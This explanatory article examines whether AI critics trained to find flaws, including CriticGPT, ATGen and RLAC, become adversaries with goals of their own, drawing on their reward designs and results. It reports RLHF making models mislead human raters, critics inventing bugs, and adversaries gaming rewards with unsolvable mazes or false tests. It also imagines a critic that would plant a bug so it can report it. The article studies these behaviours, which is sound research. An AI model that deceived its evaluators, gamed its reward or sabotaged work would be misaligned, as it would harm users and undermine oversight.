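# AI critics trained to find flaws: does the search for faults make them adversaries with goals of their own?

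## What is a flaw-finding critic, and what would make it an adversary with goals?

A flaw-finding critic is an AI model that takes a task and an answer and reports faults in the answer. The answer usually comes from another model, called the generator. A validator is anything that checks a reported fault, such as a program run, a reference solution, a person or a further model. Critics review code, mathematical proofs, summaries and scientific papers. Developers use them to help people judge a generator's work and to check that work automatically during the generator's training.

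Calling a flaw-finding critic an adversary may mean only that its job is to find faults, or it may mean that the model has come to pursue faults as an end in itself. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

### Why developers train models to find faults

Chatbots get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce high-reward outputs more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards are based on people's judgments of which of several responses is better. People can't compare millions of responses by hand, so developers train a reward model to predict the human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. This method depends on raters noticing mistakes, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that mistakes become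 subtler as models become more accurate.

Experts miss many errors even in their own field. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal added nine major errors to each of three trial reports and asked 607 of its reviewers to assess them. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so a few careless readers cannot explain the result. Programmers also miss errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short programs. The contractors took around fifty minutes on each and caught fewer of the planted bugs than language models did.

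Training on such ratings can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

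Critics are meant to shift the human's work from finding faults to checking them. It may take a person an hour to discover that a program fails on negative numbers, but ten seconds to confirm it when given an input that triggers the failure. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built an early critic in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and people who saw its critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They trained it to imitate human-written critiques, without a reward. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of code, by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to contractors' ratings of its critiques.

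### One function and three reports

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the generator writes this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    m = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The running maximum starts at 0, so the function returns 0 for the list [-3, -1], when the correct output is -1. A critic that reports this has found a real flaw, and the list is a witness, evidence that lets a validator check the claim by running the program. A complaint that `m` is a poor variable name is a nitpick, which is true but too small to matter to the user. Human reviewers leave nitpicks too, as Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) notes about the company's own engineers. If the critic reports that the function crashes on duplicates, the flaw is invented, since [5, 5] returns 5. Papers usually call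 this a hallucinated bug.

Some reports are hard to classify. The function returns 0 for an empty list, and whether that is a bug depends on what the user wanted, which the task does not state.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied much the same scheme to science. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of research papers, some from human reviewers and some from AI models. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, since a nonexistent fault cannot be significant. They then judged whether the correct criticisms were significant, and whether those of at least marginal significance came with enough evidence.

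Three measures describe how a critic performs. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. If the critic makes all three reports about `largest`, its precision is two in three if the nitpick counts as real, and one in three if only useful reports count. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and here it has caught the one serious flaw. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers in which the critic reports a fault. Measuring it requires running the critic on many sound functions, such as a version of `largest` that starts `m` at the first element of a non-empty list, and counting how often it objects.

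A critic's measured precision can double depending on which flaws count as real. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes a scan of curl's code by Anthropic's model Mythos. The scan listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team kept one, rejected three as false and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Precision was thus 20% if only vulnerabilities count and 40% if any flaw does.

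A critic can also score well on one measure and still be useless. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that, after supervised training alone, passed 98.8% of correct answers but caught only 11.4% of incorrect ones. It marked 4% of answers wrong, when 29% were. Code reviewers often err in the other direction and object too much. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tests its own tool against a rival. Some configurations of the rival had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision, while the paper's tool had 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision. Such figures need to be read with some care. *CR-Bench* (2026), for instance, counts a comment as correct only if it matches a recorded bug, so a valid comment about something else lowers precision.

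Low precision may even be what the user should want. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write the value of a report as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the user would lose 100 minutes if the bug in `largest` went unreported, would spend 5 minutes checking a report, and would waste another 20 on a false alarm. Reporting the bug then saves time on average if the chance that it is real exceeds 25/120, or about 21%. A critic tuned only to benefit the user would therefore report some suspicions that are more likely false than true. It would not report the complaint about the variable name, which is certainly correct, because acting on it saves almost no time. Invented flaws and nitpicks, taken alone, are therefore poor evidence that a critic has any interest in faults.

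### A tool, or something that wants faults

It is reasonable to start by treating a critic as a narrow tool. A spell-checker only looks for errors, and nobody thinks it wants to find them. Trębacz and colleagues call their code reviewer "a support tool", and its design fits that description. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model with different tasks, and a developer's written guidelines can move the reviewer from reporting only the most serious problems to sharing as many findings as possible, so fault-finding here looks like an adjustable setting. Mythos's scan of curl also supports this view. Besides the five supposed vulnerabilities, it described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives, and it reported nothing in the most heavily checked parts of the code. But Mythos is a general model, so the scan is weaker evidence about models whose training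 rewards them specifically for finding faults.

The opposite intuition comes from what happens when people are paid for each fault they find. The curl project began paying cash for confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2019. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the share of submissions that were confirmed fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive for what its lead developer called "made up lies". He also complained of reporters who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and had no interest in helping to fix it. Reinforcement learning can also reward a critic for each fault, over far more attempts than any bounty hunter makes. On this view, a capable enough critic would learn to get reports accepted, and might come to prefer a world with more faults to report.

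The analogy with bug bounties is useful as a warning about rewards, but much weaker as evidence about goals. Senders lost almost nothing when a report was rejected, so a flood of weak reports was to be expected. But bounty hunters wanted money before the bounty existed, whereas the question about a critic is whether training makes it want anything at all. Even a person's false report may be an honest error. The developer of curl thought that many senders of false reports sincerely believed they were helping, because an AI had misled them.

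### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a critic an adversary may mean that its reward rises when the generator fails. That is a claim about the training set-up, and one can check it by reading how the developers compute the reward. Sometimes the opposition is deliberate. In Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a human will conclude about a question, and another outputs whatever text will move the human furthest from that prediction. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic learns to tell real reasoning traces from a generator's imitations. Over five rounds, the critic trains on the imitations that fooled it, and the generator trains on those that didn't.

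The opposition can also arise unintentionally. A critic that earns a point for each confirmed flaw can earn one on `largest` only because the generator made the mistake of starting `m` at 0. Other rewards don't depend on the generator making mistakes. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts does just as well by passing the repaired function. *RefCritic* (2025) trains a critic partly on feedback from the generator's revised answer, which ties the critic's reward to the generator's improvement.

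A different claim is that the critic searches over possible faults by generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. For `largest`, it might try [7], [2, 2] and [-3, -1] and compare each output with that of a trusted program. If a critic searches, we should see it consider and drop candidates, and its reports should improve when it has more computation. Trębacz and colleagues saw something like this when they varied their reviewer's budget. With a small budget, the reviewer already found a large share of the serious issues on record, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But a program can search for faults without being a learned model. Curl's developers, for example, have for years run fuzzers, which feed other programs streams of odd inputs until something breaks.

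Alarm would be justified if the critic pursued an outcome and would change its behaviour to secure it. Testing this requires changing which actions lead to the outcome and seeing whether the critic adapts. Suppose the critic reviews a sound version of `largest` and has permission to edit it first. A critic that pursued confirmed flaws would have a reason to set `m` back to 0 and then report the bug. One that pursued working code would leave the function alone and report nothing. If the critic had only a learned habit of describing faults in whatever code it receives, the permission would make no difference. The timing of a change in behaviour also matters. If the validator stops running programs and begins to accept any claim about duplicates, a critic that switches to such claims as soon as it learns of the change shows a sign of a goal, while a switch only after many more rounds of reward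 is weaker evidence, because training can instil a new habit directly.

A critic with a goal need not be hostile, since its goal might be working code. A critic can also report faults in sound work without having a reward that opposes the generator's. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to decide whether to ask for one. That critic had learned by imitation, so it received no reward for the generator's failure.

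### Near and distant outcomes

If a critic does pursue something, it matters how far ahead the outcome lies. A myopic agent chooses each action only for its effect on the present step or episode, where an episode is one unit of training that earns one reward, here usually one review. *MONA* (2025) puts the contrast in terms of what training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

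r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. Myopic optimization keeps only r₁. When each episode consists of a single review, the sum has one term and the two amount to the same thing. Both expressions describe the training, however, and whether the resulting model is itself myopic is a further question about its behaviour.

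Suppose the critic may suggest a repair to `largest` and will also review the next version. It could advise starting `m` at -1000, which fixes the failure on [-3, -1] but leaves a bug for the next review, because [-5000, -2000] will return -1000. A myopic critic has no reason to prefer this advice to the correct repair, but it might still give it by mistake. An observer would have to compare the critic's advice when it expects to do the next review with its advice when it doesn't, and look for bad advice that appears only when it expects to.

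## What did CriticGPT learn to report, and how much of it was real?

CriticGPT learned to write critiques that paid contractors ranked highly, and the contractors were told to mark down nitpicks and false claims. After training, it reported fewer problems than ChatGPT did with the same prompt, and a larger share were real. It still often invented bugs, and some of the pressure to do so came from a search procedure outside the model that made it add comments after it had finished.

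### From imitation to reward

Saunders and colleagues had already shown that a critic that imitated people could help readers find flaws. They gave readers up to eight of the model's critiques of each summary, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. Readers working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for readers who had the critiques.

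The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted readers. Assisted readers made more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The largest gain was in minor points, though, and some of these were nitpicks. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also reports that the models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at stating what was wrong with it.

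A critic trained by imitation stays close to its examples. Saunders and colleagues thought theirs was unlikely to write a critique that no human labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning loosens that limit, because the critic can find kinds of reports that people rate highly but would never write themselves. These reports might describe bugs too subtle for most reviewers to notice, or they might be impressive nonsense. How the raters score reports determines which kind the training rewards.

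### Planting bugs and ranking critiques

McAleese and colleagues took programming questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data and kept those in which at least half the lines of the answer were Python. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT writes a critique that quotes pieces of the code and comments on each.

Most of the answers used in training contained a bug that a contractor had planted. In the paper's illustration, the original function returns n separate empty lists:

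```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor changes the last line to `return [[]] * n`. The new version looks equivalent, but it repeats a single list n times, so a change to one entry appears in all of them. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.

The planted bugs had to be hard to find. Contractors tested each bug on an existing critic, which had to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so many of the later bugs were ones that an early CriticGPT had missed. The adversarial search in the making of CriticGPT was thus done by people, who looked for bugs that the critic would miss.

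The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
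- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

For the overall score, contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. A complaint that `n_lists` is not a descriptive name, for example, would count against a critique.

Planting bugs in code made the ratings used for training more reliable. When contractors hadn't been told what was wrong with a program, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they could struggle to check an obscure claim. They agreed much more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did far worse, at least in automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

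The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps towards outputs with higher reward. CriticGPT therefore received one score for the whole critique rather than a point for each bug. A nitpick or a fake problem lowered that score only as far as such faults had affected the raters' overall judgments.

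This reward did not clearly set CriticGPT against the generator. Contractors ranked critiques of the same program, so their rankings gave the reward model no direct evidence on whether a critique of a buggy program deserves a higher reward than a critique of a sound one. But the training data could still push the critic towards false reports. If nearly every program a model reviews in training has a bug, it may learn to assume that there is one, and will then raise false alarms about sound code even if it has no goal of finding faults.

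### A search that forces more comments

The trained critic wrote rather short critiques. To get longer ones, McAleese and colleagues added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time someone uses the critic and does not change the model.

1. The procedure starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation. The critic now has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The procedure samples four different continuations.
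2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure deletes the signal with which the critic ended each critique, along with any closing paragraph that quotes no code. It then adds the quotation marker again, so the critic has to produce another comment. It samples four continuations of each critique.
4. The scoring, selection and forced continuation repeat until there have been four rounds of sampling.
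5. From all the critiques of all the rounds, the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages with comments, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number that the researchers choose.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the three later rounds starts from two critiques and produces four continuations of each, so the total is 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 critiques.

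Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 1.5 and one with five comments has a score of 1.0. If LENGTH_MODIFIER is 0.1, adding the length term gives totals of 1.7 and 1.5, so the short critique ranks higher. If it is 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the long one ranks higher. With any modifier above about 0.17, the long critique ranks higher despite its lower reward-model score.

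The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques with two, three, four or five comments on average. Unless they state otherwise, their results for "CriticGPT" come from the setting that averaged four comments. So the published figures are for a trained model combined with a search that gives a bonus for length.

### How CriticGPT compared with people and with ChatGPT

On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Human reviewers caught fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the humans wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know particular Python libraries well enough and some bugs were hard to find.

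The naturally occurring bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear error. These bugs were easier for people to find, since a person had already found each of them once, and they were less severe on average. Here contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The paper's 69% confidence intervals for these results are 60.5–65.1% and 59.6–65.8%. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still above 50%. The overall ranking also took in style and completeness, so these percentages don't measure how many of the reported bugs were real. In its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI attributes the win over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

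McAleese and colleagues estimated that, without critic training, a model would need about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text, to achieve the same gain.

In another experiment, researchers ran CriticGPT without the added search on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of the answers were for tasks other than programming. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to 6% of them.

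The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some of the difference therefore comes from the critic picking out weaker answers, and some from the critique helping the contractor see the problem. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have lowered a few ratings. The other 76% of reports were not necessarily false, since a real but minor problem would not have lowered the rating by much.

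In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem had passed the official tests and which had failed, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find failing solutions that could fool a person, but had given the critic only one attempt at each. The result is good evidence that a critic can beat people on ordinary code and still add little on the problems where people most need help. However, the critic in this test ran without the search, so the finished system might have done better.

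### Real bugs, nitpicks and inventions

CriticGPT's critiques contained far more nitpicks and invented bugs than human critiques did, but far fewer than ChatGPT's.

These rates count critiques with at least one nitpick or fake problem, so they do not measure precision. A longer critique has more chances to include one. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, then 19% of two-comment critiques will contain a false claim, and so will 41% of five-comment critiques. People had lower rates than the models partly because they wrote less. In the training data, the contractors' bug descriptions averaged about 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the models' critiques of the same kind of code averaged about 310.

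The same arithmetic helps explain one of the study's main findings, that longer critiques catch more bugs and also invent more. The chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in the critique. Models that invented bugs more often also caught real ones more often. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between caught and invented bugs by changing LENGTH_MODIFIER, but they did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have needed a separate round of data collection and training for every setting.

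The published samples mix real and doubtful reports. One task asks for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path starts with that string. CriticGPT objects that a similarly named directory would get through, and it is right, because `/safedir2/secret` also starts with `/safedir`. In the same critique, CriticGPT warns that opening the file in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the task never asked for write access. The paper acknowledges that some of these comments overstate how serious the problem is.

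Another sample concerns a program that encrypts text. CriticGPT correctly reports that the program discards the authentication tag, which the recipient needs to detect tampering. It also claims that `Cryptodome` is the preferred import name for the library pycryptodome, rather than `Crypto`. The paper notes that at least one comment in this critique is invented, and it is probably this one, because pycryptodome uses `Crypto` and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. CriticGPT also warns, correctly, that `Crypto` can clash with an older and insecure library. The false claim therefore looks like a mix-up of real facts, though a single sample can't establish how most inventions arise.

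People could filter out some of these errors. In experiments that teamed contractors with CriticGPT, the contractors started from a critique the model had written and could edit it. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own. For a given rate of false claims, the teams also produced more comprehensive critiques than the model alone did at any search setting.

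However, the filtering did not make the critiques more popular. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. This may be because raters do not penalise false claims heavily, or because they fail to notice some of them.

All of these rates depend on what the contractors believed. They agreed much better on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it contained a nitpick. Knowing about the planted bug helps a rater judge the comment that describes it, but the rater has to check every other comment without such help. If a false claim is obscure enough, it may pass as real, and training will then reward it. OpenAI reports that trainers did sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems. The sample critiques also tend to end with a demand that the programmer fix everything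 listed. This urgency might please raters, but three samples are too few to show that training produced it.

### Training made the critic more cautious

CriticGPT made fewer claims than ChatGPT, when it should have made more if the reward had taught it to pile up accusations. At the four search settings, ChatGPT's critiques averaged four, five, six and seven comments, and CriticGPT's averaged two, three, four and five. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT without the search as more conservative, with much higher precision and lower recall. On naturally occurring bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

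Part of that last result may be due to the amount of training rather than caution. The version of ChatGPT in the comparison had received much more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers also compared CriticGPT with a chat model whose training was closer in amount to its own. CriticGPT without the search had both higher precision and higher recall than this model on naturally occurring bugs. The critic training therefore made the model better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones, not just more cautious.

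Training also narrowed what CriticGPT looked for. It did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones because it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. A critic that simply valued finding faults would have no reason to ignore those errors. The pattern fits a model that learned which comments tend to rank highly, which in its training data were mostly comments about the kinds of bugs contractors insert by hand.

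The search pushed the critic to make more claims by forcing new comments whether or not anything was wrong, then adding a bonus for length. Without the forcing and the bonus, the critic goes back to short critiques. An invented bug in the fourth comment may therefore be weak evidence of what the trained model would have reported without the search.

The critic that people use includes a search that generates candidate critiques, scores them and keeps the best, so the whole system is a searcher in a straightforward sense. But a short program with fixed rules runs the search, and a researcher chose the number that sets the value of extra comments. Neither gives the underlying model a goal. The reward model also limited the search somewhat, since a long critique still needed a good score to win. With the search at its usual setting, CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems than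 ChatGPT.

The experiments gave CriticGPT few chances to reveal a goal of its own. It wrote comments on the program it was given, and could not edit the code, influence the next answer or choose what to review. If it had come to value confirmed bugs for their own sake, it could have acted on this only by writing better or more convincing critiques, which a critic with no such goal would also have learned to do.

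The study also covers only a small part of what code reviewers do. The answers averaged between 300 and 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code, and CriticGPT could not look through a project's other files. The researchers did not investigate bugs spread across many parts of a program or test whether a generator trained with the critic's help would write better code. They warned that critics might add consistent biases of their own to the ratings. Training had reduced nitpicks and invented bugs, but their absolute rate was "still quite high". Trębacz and colleagues later judged that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", and they built OpenAI's next code reviewer to put precision ahead of recall.

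## How do test-generating judges hunt for failing inputs?

A test-generating judge reads a problem and a program, and reports a fault as an input and the output a correct program would give. Reinforcement learning has made small models much better at this, mostly because they learned to predict the correct output more often. A wrong expected output makes correct code look faulty, so during training developers check each test against a reference solution, a program they already believe is correct.

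### An input and its correct output

Programmers call such a pair a unit test. For `largest`, which starts its running maximum at 0, the test ([-3, -1], -1) exposes the bug. The test ([2, 5], 5) is correct but doesn't expose it. The test ([2, 5], 2) is wrong. The function correctly returns 5, but anyone who compares that with the expected 2 will record a failure. Running the program therefore can't show whether a reported flaw is real unless the validator also has the right answer.

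*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid test as one whose input the task allows and whose output every correct solution must return. By this definition, `largest` has no valid test on the empty list, because correct solutions may return different outputs for it.

"Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging" reports a trade-off between finding an input that exposes a bug and knowing the correct output for it. The inputs most likely to expose a bug tend to be unusual cases, and models more often predict the wrong output for those. The paper's method, UTGen, trains a model by imitation. A language model inserts errors into correct programs and then proposes inputs, and the researchers keep those on which the correct and altered programs give different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected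 output, and the model explains why that output is right. The model then trains on the explanations and tests. The paper counts a test as useful if its input exposes the bug and its expected output is correct. UTGen produced useful tests 7.59 percentage points more often than other ways of getting tests from language models.

False tests do the most harm when another model acts on them. If a repair model receives the false test ([2, 5], 2), it will try to change correct behaviour. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling eight predictions of each output and discarding the test unless more than half agree. They also undo any repair that doesn't raise the share of generated tests that the program passes.

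### How ATGen scores a test

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, replaced imitation with a reward. The model sees a problem and a faulty program, reasons in text, and writes one test. Its reward is

R = w_acc × R_acc + w_attack × R_attack + w_format × R_format,

where the weights w set how much each part counts.

- R_acc is for output accuracy. The reference solution runs on the input, and its result must equal the expected output.
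- R_attack is for attack success. The faulty program must crash or return something other than the expected output. A test can earn this part only if its expected output is correct.
- R_format is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

Li and colleagues weighted the three parts equally. If every weight is 1 and each part is either 1 or 0, the three tests of `largest` score as follows.

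| Test | Reward with the correctness rule | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| ([-3, -1], -1), exposes the bug | 3 | 3 |
| ([2, 5], 5), correct but exposes nothing | 2 | 2 |
| ([2, 5], 2), false | 1 | 2 |

Without the rule, the false test earns the attack point because the function returns 5 when the test expects 2. It then scores the same as a correct test that finds no fault.

ATGen uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several tests for the same program and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the three tests above form a group, the average reward with the rule is 2, so training makes the first test more likely and the false third test less likely. Without the rule, the average is 2⅓, and training discourages the correct second test as much as the false third.

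The rule preserves the model's incentive to predict outputs correctly. Let p be the chance that the model predicts the output correctly, and q the chance that a correct test exposes the bug. Suppose the format is always right and the program's output never happens to match a wrong prediction. The expected reward with the rule is 1 + p + pq. Without it, every wrong prediction also earns the attack point. This adds 1 − p, so the separate reward for accuracy cancels out and the total becomes 2 + pq. When q is close to zero, because the bug is very subtle or the program is sound, the model would then gain almost nothing from predicting outputs correctly.

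Li and colleagues tested a milder change, giving the attack point to any input that makes the faulty program fail, even if the model's expected output was wrong. Under that reward, ([-3, -1], -3) earns the point and ([2, 5], 2) doesn't. The share of inputs that exposed a bug rose from 47.09% to 62.56%, while the share of correct outputs fell from 65.64% to 44.67%. The model had moved towards riskier inputs, but the share of usable tests, which both expose a bug and give the correct output, stayed at about 30%.

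### Mazes with no way out

Researchers who train agents in simulated environments met the same problem earlier. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted an adversary to design mazes where another agent could learn to navigate. If the adversary is rewarded only for making the agent do worse, it can wall off the goal, which gives the agent the lowest possible score and nothing to learn. The false test ([2, 5], 2) is like a maze with no route to the goal, since no correct program can pass it.

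Their solution, called PAIRED, puts a second agent in each maze. This agent, the antagonist, is on the adversary's side, and the agent in training is the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores, known as regret:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist).

If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the adversary's reward is the difference, 0.5. If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and the adversary's reward is also zero, so it can get a positive reward only from mazes that can be solved.

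ATGen's reference solution plays the same role as the antagonist, because a test earns the attack point only if a correct program would pass it. Unlike the reference solution, which should be correct from the start, the antagonist has to learn, so a solvable maze that is still too hard for it earns nothing.

An adversary that walls off a maze's goal doesn't necessarily want the agent to fail. If its reward counts only the agent's failures, unsolvable mazes score highest, so training leads it to build them. A reward without the correctness rule would likewise favor false tests. Those tests would show that the reward was badly designed, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the model wants programs to be broken.

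### Bugs that the current test misses

A model that trains on a fixed set of faulty programs soon learns to expose the easy ones, so ATGen replaces them as training goes on. After the model writes a test, a separate code generator (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) attempts the same problem many times. ATGen looks for an attempt that passes the model's test but fails at least one of the human-written tests for the problem.

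Suppose the current test for `largest` is ([-3, -1], -1). A program that starts `m` at -1000 passes it but still fails on [-5000, -2000]. The procedure would replace the original program with this one, and the model would have to look for lists of very low numbers. The "adaptive" version makes this replacement only if the model has already exposed the original bug.

Li and colleagues describe the code generator as an adversary, but it receives no reward and doesn't learn. It just tries to solve the problem, and a filter keeps the failures that suit the training. When they instead instructed the generator to write subtly flawed code that would pass the test, the share of tests that were correct and exposed a bug fell from 36.22% to 32.71%. That was below the 34.02% of a model trained with no replacement. They think the deliberate bugs were unnatural, so the model being trained fell back on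 the easier reward for correct outputs.

The experiments used 3,000 problems from two collections, APPS and Codeforces. GPT-4o-mini's faulty attempts at these problems provided 16,822 problem-program pairs for training and 911 for testing. Li and colleagues trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). Their main measure, the attack rate, is the share of tests that have a correct output and make the faulty program fail.

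| Model | Correct outputs | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| UTGen (7B) | 31.83% | 16.24% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% |
| ATGen (7B), no replacement of bugs | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| ATGen (7B), adaptive | 74.42% | 36.99% |

ATGen's attack rate is more than twice UTGen's. Some of the gap may come from the training data, because ATGen was trained on problems from the same collections as the benchmark, while UTGen's published recipe uses a more general dataset. Most of ATGen's improvement came from the reward. Replacing the bugs added about three points, or closer to two if the second figure for the adaptive version, 36.22%, is used.

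ATGen found more bugs because far fewer of its tests had the wrong expected output. Dividing each model's attack rate by its share of correct outputs gives the share of tests with a correct output that exposed the bug, which was 54% for the untrained model, 51% for UTGen and 50% for ATGen. This comparison is rough because each model gets different tests right, but it gives no sign that training made the model better at choosing inputs that expose bugs.

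A program can fail a generated test because the test's expected output is wrong. If faulty programs fail every such test, about 59% of failures on ATGen's tests reveal a real bug, compared with 19% on UTGen's. These figures apply only to programs that contain a bug. On a correct program, every failure is a false alarm, and a model that gets a quarter of its expected outputs wrong would often cause one.

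Searching for subtler bugs also produced more false tests, even with the correctness rule in place. Allowing the code generator up to 30 attempts instead of 10 raised the share of inputs that exposed a bug from 47.96% to 49.94%, but lowered the share of correct outputs from 74.09% to 70.69%. This drop would be expected if unusual inputs are harder to reason about, even if the model's goals stayed the same.

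### A critic that wins when the generator loses

ATGen's code generator has nothing at stake. In *RLAC* (2025), the generator and the critic train together and their rewards are directly opposed. The method starts from the fact that an answer can go wrong in a great many ways. A biography is accurate only if every claim in it is true, and a program is correct only if it handles every allowed input. Checking everything is expensive or impossible, so a critic learns to pick the one criterion that the answer is most likely to fail. The objective is

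max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)],

where s is the task, a the generator's answer, c the criterion that the critic picks, and E the average over many tasks. R is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For `largest`, the input [2, 5] gives R = 1 and the input [-3, -1] gives R = 0. When the validator confirms a failure, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. The two rewards always add up to 1, so each side gains only what the other loses, as in a zero-sum game.

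The same kind of objective led to walled-off mazes. It avoids that outcome here only because the critic has to choose from criteria that a correct answer would meet, and the validator enforces this. For biographies, the critic names a sentence and an allegedly false claim in it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes the claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could attribute an obvious falsehood to the biography and win every time. For code, the critic supplies only an input, and a reference solution supplies the expected output, so the critic can't get that output wrong.

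FactScore, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports, rose from 0.653 to 0.889 for eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters. A rival method that checks every claim reached 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. On code, the new method beat training on existing test suites by less than one point, averaging 53.2 compared with 52.3 over nine benchmark scores for one starting model, and 56.6 compared with 55.9 for another. It ran 192,000 tests in training, compared with about 7.86 million for the existing suites, but it also used only 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000.

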